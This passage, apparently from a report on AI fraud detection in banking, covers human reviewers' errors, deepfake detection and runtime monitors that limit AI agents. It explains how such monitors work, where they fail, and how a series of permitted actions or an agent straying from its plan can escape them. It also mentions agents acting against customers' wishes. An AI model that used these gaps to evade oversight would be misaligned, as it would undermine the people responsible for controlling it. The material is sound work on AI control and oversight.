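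Adding a reviewer in this position raises the share of fraud the bank misses from 10 to 28 percent, but the bank blocks far fewer honest customers. The table is based on the assumption that the reviewer wrongly stops 3 percent of the genuine payments she sees.

| Arrangement | Payments reviewed a day | Fraud missed | Genuine payments stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model blocks everything it flags | None | 10% | 50,000 |
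| A reviewer decides on flagged payments | 50,900 | 28% | 1,500 |
| Model and reviewer both check everything | 10 million | 2% | 348,000 |

Checking everything twice would take 500,000 hours a day. A bank might be able to check new accounts twice, since there are far fewer of them, but not payments.

The 3 percent is an assumption from *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud. Its designers found no public source for that figure or for how long a review takes. Their simulated analysts refuse 85 percent of flagged payments from stolen accounts, but only 55 percent of those that a fraudster has talked the customer into making. If the 55 percent is right, and the model still misses 10 percent, about half of all such scams would get through.

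### When both make the same mistake

The 2 percent figure depends on independence. Without that assumption, the calculation is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the model missed)

The last term is 20 percent only if the frauds that fool the model are no harder for a person to catch than other frauds. Suppose an identity check has the same two error rates, and 8 percent of impostors use a fake face that always fools both the model and the reviewer. The model then misses another 2 percent of impostors, and the reviewer another 12 percent. Even if these other misses are independent, both checks fail for about 8.3 percent of impostors, four times the earlier figure. That share will rise further as more attackers use the fake.

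In face recognition, people's ability to catch an algorithm's false matches varies with the algorithm and its security setting, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). People can catch far more of one algorithm's false matches than another's even when the two are similarly accurate, perhaps because one relies on the same facial features as people do. Standards for biometric tests do not cover the combined performance of algorithm and reviewer. A bank would therefore have to run its own test, using pairs of faces that its algorithm has wrongly matched, because random pairs of strangers would be too easy to tell apart.

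People are not very good at comparing unfamiliar faces, even without difficult pairs. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average error rate at 10 to 30 percent, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from barely better than guessing to almost perfect, so the bank's choice of whom to hire matters a good deal.

Combining people and software can help when they make different mistakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research in which combining human and model judgments of deepfakes improved accuracy. But that research also found that a wrong answer from the model could push people towards the wrong decision.

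### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking people for a judgment, showing them the software's answer, and counting how often they change a correct judgment to follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recommends this method because it separates automation bias from other causes of error.

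Passport control inspired some of the clearest experiments. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, asked people to compare pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different" on screen. Most of the labels were right, but in all three experiments people's accuracy fell when a label was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes early work in which people followed such labels even after being told to ignore them. It also found that people relied on the machine more when hurried. That is a concern for an analyst with three minutes per alert, although *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on time pressure across tasks.

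The effect is not always large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public. People abandoned their own answer for incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9 percent in one group and 9.0 percent in the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A bank should expect fewer corrections if its analysts can accept the model's recommendation with one click but must write a reason for overruling it.

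Experienced staff may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result, and the few with experts doing familiar work found a much weaker effect. A bank therefore cannot apply an error rate from such experiments to its own analysts.

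### Rare targets

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. The same pattern appears when people compare faces. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people in one experiment missed 25 percent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 percent when a tenth were.

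*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, much as a bank might raise the threshold *t* on a face check. They did not become worse at telling targets from other items.

A simple model shows how much the analyst's threshold can matter. Suppose the level of suspicion she feels about each case can be given a number. The numbers for genuine payments follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those for frauds follow one with an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she reports every case above 1.5, she misses 7 percent of frauds and wrongly stops 7 percent of genuine payments. If she raises her threshold to 2.5, she misses 31 percent of frauds and wrongly stops 0.6 percent of genuine payments.

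When 2 cases in 100 are fraud, the higher threshold reduces the reviewer's errors from 6.7 to 1.2 percent of all cases, so it makes sense if she wants to be right as often as possible. But the bank may lose much more from a missed fraud than from a delayed payment, and would then want her to keep the lower threshold.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, but the effect was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Fraud analysts rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for a bank. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results.

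Attention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches with rare and common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Whatever the cause, a bank that tests its analysts on cases of which half are fraudulent will probably overestimate how much fraud they catch at work.

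### Alert overload

Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches the company's network for attacks. These teams complain of alert fatigue, and *FAA Framework* (2025) reports the same complaint among card fraud investigators. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites *99% False Positives*, a study of security analysts' views by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic. The invented bank's figure of 98 percent is close to the one in that title, although the title's figure is not a measured average.

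One measure of overload is the share of alerts that nobody decides on. Suppose the bank's team has time to review 40,000 of its 50,900 daily alerts, picks them at random, and lets the remaining payments through at the end of the day. The share of fraud missed rises from 28 to 43 percent, even if tiredness doesn't make the analysts less accurate. If the bank blocks the unreviewed payments instead, it stops about 10,700 genuine ones a day.

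### Recognising fake faces and voices

Reviewers of identity checks also have to judge pictures, recordings and video calls. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, asked 172 people to distinguish real faces and voices from synthetic ones. Half were synthetic, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Participants judged 65.5 percent of the faces and 54.0 percent of the voices correctly. People who did well with faces did not reliably do well with voices, and their confidence about a voice did not predict whether they were right.

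*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports two tests with 604 listeners in all. In the first, listeners knew that some clips were AI-made and had to pick them out. In the second, they heard two clips and had to say whether the same person was speaking, without any warning about AI. Listeners in the second test mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, but typically mistook a different person with a similar voice for the speaker in only about 11 percent of cases. The second test is closer to the position of bank staff on an ordinary call, and to that of the Fideuram chairman, who recognised the lawyer's voice.

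Videos seem somewhat easier to judge. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognised 72 percent of deepfake videos, but they were as confident about the fakes as about the real ones.

| Material | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 57% | 74% | Ivory and colleagues |
| Voices | 51% | 56% | Ivory and colleagues |
| Voices | 61% | 67% | Barrington and colleagues |
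| Videos | 72% | 79% | *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* |

In every row, people were more likely to accept a fake than to reject something genuine. Knowing the person may not help much. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell AI pictures of faces they knew from real photographs.

It is less clear whether software detects fake videos better than people do. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 63.3 percent of the videos correctly in one standard collection and 59.5 percent in another. Automatic detectors had scored between 87.5 and 97.5 percent on the first collection. But detectors often do much worse on fakes from newer tools, and *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people outperformed them on recent video fakes, with people scoring an AUC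 of 0.93. That score came from averaging several people's ratings of each video, whereas a bank usually assigns one reviewer to a case. Even so, the participants missed about 29 percent of the fakes.

Newer fakes are sometimes easier for people to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five image generators. Before any training, participants judged about 57 percent of single images correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 (2020). They got almost 90 percent right with fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024), probably because its faces look too smooth and perfect.

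Guo and colleagues found that training helped most when it covered the generator that made the images. People who studied the typical flaws of GPT-5's images raised their accuracy on those images from 82 to 94 percent, while people who took a general course did not improve. The general course lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion images from 88 to 81 percent. Participants who returned five months later showed no significant loss of skill. But a bank rarely knows in advance which generator a fraudster will use.

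Another option is to hire super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that untrained super-recognisers spotted 41 percent of synthetic faces, against about 30 percent for other people. After a five-minute lesson, a new group of super-recognisers spotted 64 percent and a new group of other people spotted 51 percent. Of the two trained groups, only the super-recognisers could tell real faces from synthetic ones better than chance.

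### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

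People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). So a vendor can truthfully say that its software improves analysts' work, even when the software would do better on its own.

The outcome depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

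| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software. AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so adding a person probably now makes results worse on more tasks than it did then. The experiments varied widely, and many used students or online workers. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may have to stay involved anyway for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

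Amarasinghe and colleagues tested professionals on their usual work. Three fraud analysts reviewed 500 real orders under each of several conditions.

| What the analysts saw | Fraud caught | Genuine orders wrongly stopped | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 49% | 19% | 79 s |
| Details and the model's score | 49% | 12% | 51 s |
| Details, score and an explanation of the score | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 s |

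The score saved time and spared some honest customers, but the analysts still caught only about half the fraud. The model was unsure about these orders, so the analysts might do better on an ordinary mix of alerts. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model and the analysts were relying on the same signals.

A reviewer adds most when she can get information the model does not have. At the retailer, an analyst could pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague, who might phone the customer. At a bank, a call may reveal a scam that cannot be seen in the payment data, though calling works less well if the scammer has told the customer what to say.

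People can also handle cases the software was not designed for. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* gives this as a reason to keep them involved, since a person can tell when an automatic face match is inappropriate and take over when it fails. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that software in turn helped people catch rare mismatched faces, but could also bias them.

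### Do the usual remedies work?

The most popular remedy is to explain the model's score, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the model's confidence made a significant difference. In the retailer's trial, explanations slowed the analysts down and left them more confident, but did not significantly improve their decisions. An earlier trial with the same analysts reported that explanations improved accuracy, but half of the orders in that trial were fraudulent and the results did not account for the value of each order.

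Some kinds of help do improve human review. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a small study of security alerts, a single pointer to the relevant data raised people's accuracy from 65.4 to 86.5 percent. Giving pointers over several rounds brought no gain and left people unsure which display to trust. The wording of advice can also matter, as *The message matters* found when it varied how a computer phrased yes-or-no recommendations to people searching scans for cancer.

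Forcing people to wait before they answer has done little to stop them missing rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which a delay failed to remove this effect. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is more promising, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. This is hard to do with a queue of alerts because the analyst already knows that the model flagged every case, so the bank would have to mix in some unflagged payments.

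There is better evidence for planting test cases. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues tested a similar method on students searching for rare letters, adding one planted target for every three to five real trials and pointing it out afterwards. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common. However, when people searched for two kinds of target and only one kind was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Planting copies of past frauds may therefore not help reviewers detect new kinds.

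Adding one planted case for every five alerts would take the invented bank about 500 hours a day. But the bank would learn how often its analysts miss fraud, which it cannot easily learn from real cases. If an analyst misses 20 of 100 planted frauds, her true miss rate for that kind of case is probably between 13 and 29 percent.

Adding a second reviewer could catch more fraud, but the evidence is mixed. If both must approve a payment, and each independently misses 20 percent of flagged fraud, together they release only 4 percent of it, and the share of all fraud missed falls from 28 to 13.6 percent. The gain would be smaller if both miss the same fraud, as two tired people may well do. Of the trials that Becker and colleagues review, one found that a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect and another found that it did not. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's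 decision, since *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites evidence that a human partner's answer biases people much as a computer's does.

The case for ranking alerts better comes more from calculation than from trials. If the 40,000 alerts that the overloaded team has time to review contained 95 percent of the flagged fraud, the share of all fraud missed would fall from 43 to 32 percent. Reducing false alarms would help more. Cutting the false-alarm rate *f* from 0.5 to 0.1 percent would shrink the queue to about 10,900 alerts and the work to about 545 hours. Of those alerts, 8 percent would be real, which should also make analysts less inclined to dismiss them.

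No ranking of alerts can recover the 100 frauds a day that the model never flagged. They are spread among almost 10 million other payments, so an analyst checking unflagged payments at random would need about 5,000 hours to find one of them.

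## Checking the AI's actions instead of the AI

A bank can prove little about a trained model, and its analysts miss fraud and stop honest customers. But engineers don't have to prove a component correct if a small program checks the component's outputs before they take effect and blocks any that break a rule. They need to prove only that program correct, whether the component is a neural network, an AI agent or a person. This works wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

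### Answers that carry their own evidence

Suppose a bank wants to split its payments staff into two teams, and has a list of pairs of people who must not be on the same team. A program reports that no such split exists. The manager can't tell whether that is true or the result of a bug.

A certifying algorithm gives evidence with every answer. Suppose a program must split people into two teams, given a list of pairs who must be kept apart. If a split exists, the program prints the two teams, and a checker goes down the list to confirm that they separate every pair. If no split exists, the program prints a loop with an odd number of people, such as Ana, Ben and Carla, in which each person is listed as a pair with the next. The teams would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number. The checker only has to count the people and confirm that each pair of neighbours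 is on the list.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this problem as its opening example, stated in terms of graphs. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or that such a loop exists whenever a split is impossible. The checker is often simple enough to verify formally even when the main program is not. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but each depends on an exact definition of a right answer.

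Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to programs from strangers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee showed how an operating system could run such a program if it came with a formal proof of safety. In the method Necula describes in *Proof-Carrying Code*, the owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read. The programmer supplies the program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer checks both with a short validator, and if the proof is valid, the program can run any number of times without further checks. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the validation fails or the altered program is still safe. The owner has to trust only the validator and the policy.

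Proof assistants such as Lean make it possible to check an AI system's mathematical proofs without checking the system itself. The AI can write a proof many thousands of lines long, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem to confirm that it is the one they wanted, because the kernel checks only that the proof is valid.

A digital signature is also evidence hard to produce and easy to check. When a customer's registered phone signs an amount and a payee, the bank can check the signature exactly, assuming nobody can forge one without the key. No such evidence exists for a live face, because a replayed video can contain the same pixels as a new one. If the camera signed its pictures, the signature would show which device took them, but not whether a person or a screen was in front of it.

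### Testing each action against a policy

The bank's security agent chooses actions instead of producing answers of this kind. It studies logins and payments and can, for example, block an account that a thief seems to be using. The bank can't prove that the agent will choose well, but it can limit the damage from a bad choice by putting a runtime monitor between the agent and the accounts. The monitor is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and stops those that break a rule.

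Suppose the agent may block an account only under three conditions. The account holds at most 10,000 pounds, the agent has blocked fewer than 50 accounts in the past hour, and the block ends by itself within 24 hours. These conditions limit the amount, the number and the reversibility of the agent's actions. In the temporal logic used earlier for the analyst's console, the rule is

G (block(*c*, *h*) → balance(*c*) ≤ 10,000 ∧ *N* < 50 ∧ *h* ≤ 24)

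Here block(*c*, *h*) is a block on account *c* for *h* hours, and *N* is the number of blocks the monitor has allowed in the past hour. The arrow means "only if", and ∧ means "and". The agent proposes three actions:

| Time | Proposed action | Balance | *N* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Block account A for 12 hours | £2,300 | 49 | Allowed, and *N* rises to 50 |
| 10:01 | Block account B for 12 hours | £2,300 | 50 | Refused because of the number, and sent to an analyst |
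| 15:00 | Block account C with no end date | £800 | 0 | Refused because the block would not end by itself |

The proposals for accounts A and B are alike except for what happened before them, so the monitor has to keep a count.

The rule gives a guarantee that testing the agent could not. The agent can block at most 24 × 50 = 1,200 accounts in any 24 hours, and every block ends within that time, so it can never have more than 1,200 accounts blocked at once. This holds even if an attacker takes full control of the agent, provided that the agent has no other access to the accounts and the monitor takes balances and times from the bank's own records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that more discriminating policies can depend on records that an attacker can write to.

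All 1,200 accounts could still belong to honest customers. The monitor limits the number of mistakes without making any single decision more accurate.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program run can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which every violation happens at a definite moment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this result to AI agents, whose actions often cannot be undone. A monitor can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by keeping a running total and refusing any transfer that would exceed the cap.

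Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". If the monitor lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed. For the same reason, the bank's monitor cannot enforce a rule that an analyst eventually reviews every block. It can instead enforce the 24-hour limit, which ends a block even if nobody reviews it.

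Other rules are hard to enforce because they depend on meaning. A program can check whether a transfer exceeds 500 pounds, but it needs a trained classifier to judge whether an email contains personal data, so the guarantee is only as good as the classifier. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that, for any monitor with the same information, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false blocks. Choosing the threshold *t* in a face check involves the same trade-off.

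### Tests on working agents

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a plan verified in advance. A language model writes the plan as a flowchart of tool calls, and an automatic prover checks that no path through it breaks a rule. One airline rule, for example, allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of it. The monitor then checks each actual call, because the agent may depart from its plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another way to finish the task.

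Checking the plan also helps with rules about what the agent must do later. One rule required the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, a monitor can't check whether it will read the file back, but the prover can check that every successful path through the plan includes that step.

He and colleagues tried the system with four language models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders and files. It broke no rules, while no other method avoided violations on more than 93 percent of tasks. The perfect score follows largely from the design, since the monitor blocks breaches of the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. But the monitor was essential, because without it, verified plans still led to 12 violations on 50 airline tasks with one model and 22 with another.

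Under the new system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 percent under the best alternative method. Each task cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without any monitor. The file tasks were much harder, and no model using the new system completed more than 19 percent of them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking actions can raise an agent's success rate, because one bad action can corrupt records so badly that the agent cannot finish the task.

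### Rules about uncertain facts

A monitor may have only a probability that a fact is true, for instance that a file is confidential. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit on the probability that an agent's actions break a policy.

In their example, an agent uses a tool to remove confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B, and prepares to send it to an outside company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance that confidential data remains in file A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is

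0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that file A contains. In the worst case, every failure happens when file A is confidential, which raises 0.09 to 0.1, and none of these failures happens when file B is confidential too. The chance of a leak is then

0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

A company that blocks any action with a risk of 30 percent or more would stop the message under the worst-case calculation and send it under the other. The two calculations can differ by much more than this. A tool that misses an item once may well miss it again, so running it twice on the same file may not cut its failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent.

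The exact worst case is slow to compute because *n* uncertain facts have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its result may be too high but is never too low. If the result is within the company's limit, so is the true risk, under three assumptions:

- Engineers have measured how often each tool fails, on representative data, and use a cautious upper estimate.
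- Attackers cannot make the tools fail more often.
- The monitor knows in advance what each command does to the data.

A bank would have the most trouble with the assumption about attackers, since fraudsters look for inputs on which its tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do not test that assumption.

The researchers ran the method on 197 sequences of typed commands and 377 records of agents using tools, with three different risk limits. It blocked every case whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98 percent of the cases it blocked were over the limit. A method that assumed independence caught 60 to 92 percent of the cases over the limit. The new calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, the researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out cases with more than 12 facts and rules. The results show that the new calculation is close to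 the exact one on small cases, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

The limit also becomes less useful over long runs. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry a 1 percent risk, and nobody knows how the risks are related, the chance that at least one action goes wrong could be as high as 100 percent. A bank would then have to stop the agent or ask a person to approve each action.

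### A simple fallback

When a monitor blocks an action, the system has to do something else. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified component takes over from a complex, unverified one.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any. If the fast program finishes on time and a quick check confirms the order, the system uses its result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is full of bugs or a person sorts by hand instead.

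Nobody can check a steering command for an aircraft in this way, because there is no quick test of whether it is right. The system can instead check that the aircraft would remain in a state from which a simpler controller could recover. Mehmood (2021) describes the original design as an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers have to trust the baseline controller and the decision module, but not the advanced controller. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

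A bank could do something similar with its fraud model. If the model returns no score within 200 milliseconds, a simple rule could hold payments above 1,000 pounds to new payees and release the rest. Sha lists three properties that engineers would have to verify:

- Protection: a fault in the model cannot damage the simple rule or the switch.
- Timeliness: the simple rule runs before the payment is due.
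- Fault tolerance: the simple rule works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have allowed for, such as a missing score or a damaged file.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Engineers know a range of conditions in which a plane's simpler controller can keep it stable. A bank has no equally safe state, since holding every payment breaks the access requirement and releasing every payment breaks the authority requirement. The switch also reacts only to failures it can detect. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a low score, on time and in the right format, the simple rule never runs.

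### Weak judges and strong provers

The certificates described so far are fixed pieces of evidence. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a weak checker can also question a powerful prover.

Suppose a seller tells a colour-blind buyer that two otherwise identical cards have different colours. The buyer holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then asks the seller whether he did. If the colours differ, the seller can always answer correctly. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is

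(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

The buyer ends up almost certain of something he cannot see. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that a fast checker can use random questions in the same way to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if solving the problem would take an astronomically long time.

Debate applies this idea to AI. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Each tries to expose errors in the other's case, and they narrow the dispute until it depends on one small point that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge able to check only simple claims could in theory settle the same huge class of problems as in Shamir's theorem.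 In their experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 89 percent when two debaters chose them.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while language models that could read the stories debated the answers. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

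The theory needs a precise question with a right answer, and a last step that the judge can check reliably. It also needs an honest debater who can find the flaw in a false argument, which may be difficult if the argument is long.

Decisions about fraud alerts seldom meet these conditions. When the customer sends 900 pounds to a new payee, one debater could point out that the payee's account is only a week old, and the judge could check that. But the answer may depend on a phone call that the bank did not hear and neither debater can quote, so the judge would have to choose the more plausible story. Whether a payment is suspicious enough to block also depends on how the bank weighs a theft against an inconvenience, so there may be no right answer. Debate is better suited to narrower questions that reliable logs can settle, such as whether a particular program changed a particular file.

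### Wrong rules and permitted steps

A monitor enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a good one. The researchers spent a few hours on each of their three sets of tasks, turning written policies into 24 to 41 formal rules. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers checked them against the policy clause by clause. When they later audited the results, they still found rules to correct and add. A bank's policies are longer, and staff may disagree about what they mean.

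*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) automates more of this work. One language model translates written instructions into formal rules, and another criticises the result. On a set of medical tasks, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. A person still has to validate the rules, because wider coverage doesn't guarantee that each one means what the policy's writers intended.

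Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted. Under the bank's rule, the agent could block the same account for 24 hours every day for a month. Each block would pass the check, but the customer would have no access for the whole month. The bank could prevent this by capping the total hours each account can be blocked, but only if it anticipates the problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that runtime monitors for agents provide guarantees over only one or a few steps.

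*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee by attaching labels to data. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and repeats the same upload command. This time the monitor refuses, because the copying has given the report the label "sensitive". The label stays with the data however many times it is copied.

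The Tether system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what it does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as data passing from the first to the second, which causes some false alarms. In tests on two collections of programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope. It also blocked 2.3 percent of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0 percent in the other.

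Tether's limits matter a great deal for a bank. It cannot trace work with some systems, such as databases, in detail, so its monitor can only block access to them altogether. It also does not cover harmful actions that break no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues can prove in Lean that a policy has a property such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". But the protection also depends on the operating system, the software that observes each command, and the software that interprets those observations.

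### When the checker fails

A faulty checker can do more damage than the thing it checks. CrowdStrike, a security company, makes software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and monitors it for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a content update, a data file describing suspicious behaviour for the software to detect.

The file used a format with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never needed the missing value. The new file required a comparison with that value, so the software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

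CrowdStrike had a validator to catch faulty files before release. According to the company's analysis, published that August, the validator passed the file because it was designed on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. The fault lay in the content update, its validator, and software that did not check the length of its own list, rather than in an AI model.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

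A check on the length of the list would have prevented the outage, and sending the file to a small group of machines first would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike introduced both measures afterwards. Proving that the validator met its specification would not have prevented the outage if the specification itself had given the number as 21. The outage also shows why Sha's protection property matters. The security software ran inside the core of the operating system, so its fault brought down the whole machine.

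The bank has to decide in advance what happens if its monitor crashes. If the agent can then act freely, the limit of 1,200 blocked accounts no longer holds. If the agent has to stop, thieves may keep using accounts that it would have blocked. Stopping is probably better here, because analysts can still block accounts by hand.

### Whose action is it?

A monitor can check what an action is much more easily than who wanted it. US banks faced this problem in October 2026, when they found personal AI agents in customers' accounts. Some agents use the customer's password, and others connect through intermediaries. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) gives the example of Muse, a Meta assistant that connects to accounts through the data-sharing service Plaid.

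Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many banks cannot tell whether an agent is acting on the customer's instructions. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, according to people familiar with the decision, although its spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. However, CBS News reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said most of the activity came from customers who had chosen to share their passwords and did not amount to cyberattacks.

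A correct password may come from the customer, from an AI agent doing what she asked, or from an agent doing something she never asked for. If the bank receives the same login data in all three cases, no checker that uses only that data can tell them apart. Clues such as typing speed may help distinguish a person from an agent, but the bank would have to measure their error rates, and they would not show what the customer had asked the agent to do.

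Read-only access avoids part of the problem, because a monitor can let an agent see balances and refuse every attempt to move money without knowing what the customer wanted. According to Mills, most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Sacks also suggested it, and called for more caution with agents that can make payments.

A bank that wanted to allow payments could give each agent its own credentials and ask the customer to sign a permission on her registered phone. For example, she might let an agent pay her electricity company up to 150 pounds a month until the end of the year. The bank could check the signature, payee, date and running total exactly. But if the agent paid a 70-pound bill twice by mistake, both payments would pass these checks.

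## How banks and regulators approve these systems

A monitor with good rules limits what an AI agent can do, but somebody still has to decide whether the bank may use the agent. That decision will be based on a mixture of proofs, error rates and assumptions about people. Aviation has a long-established procedure for approving software, but it depends on conditions that a bank mostly cannot meet.

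### What aircraft certification presupposes

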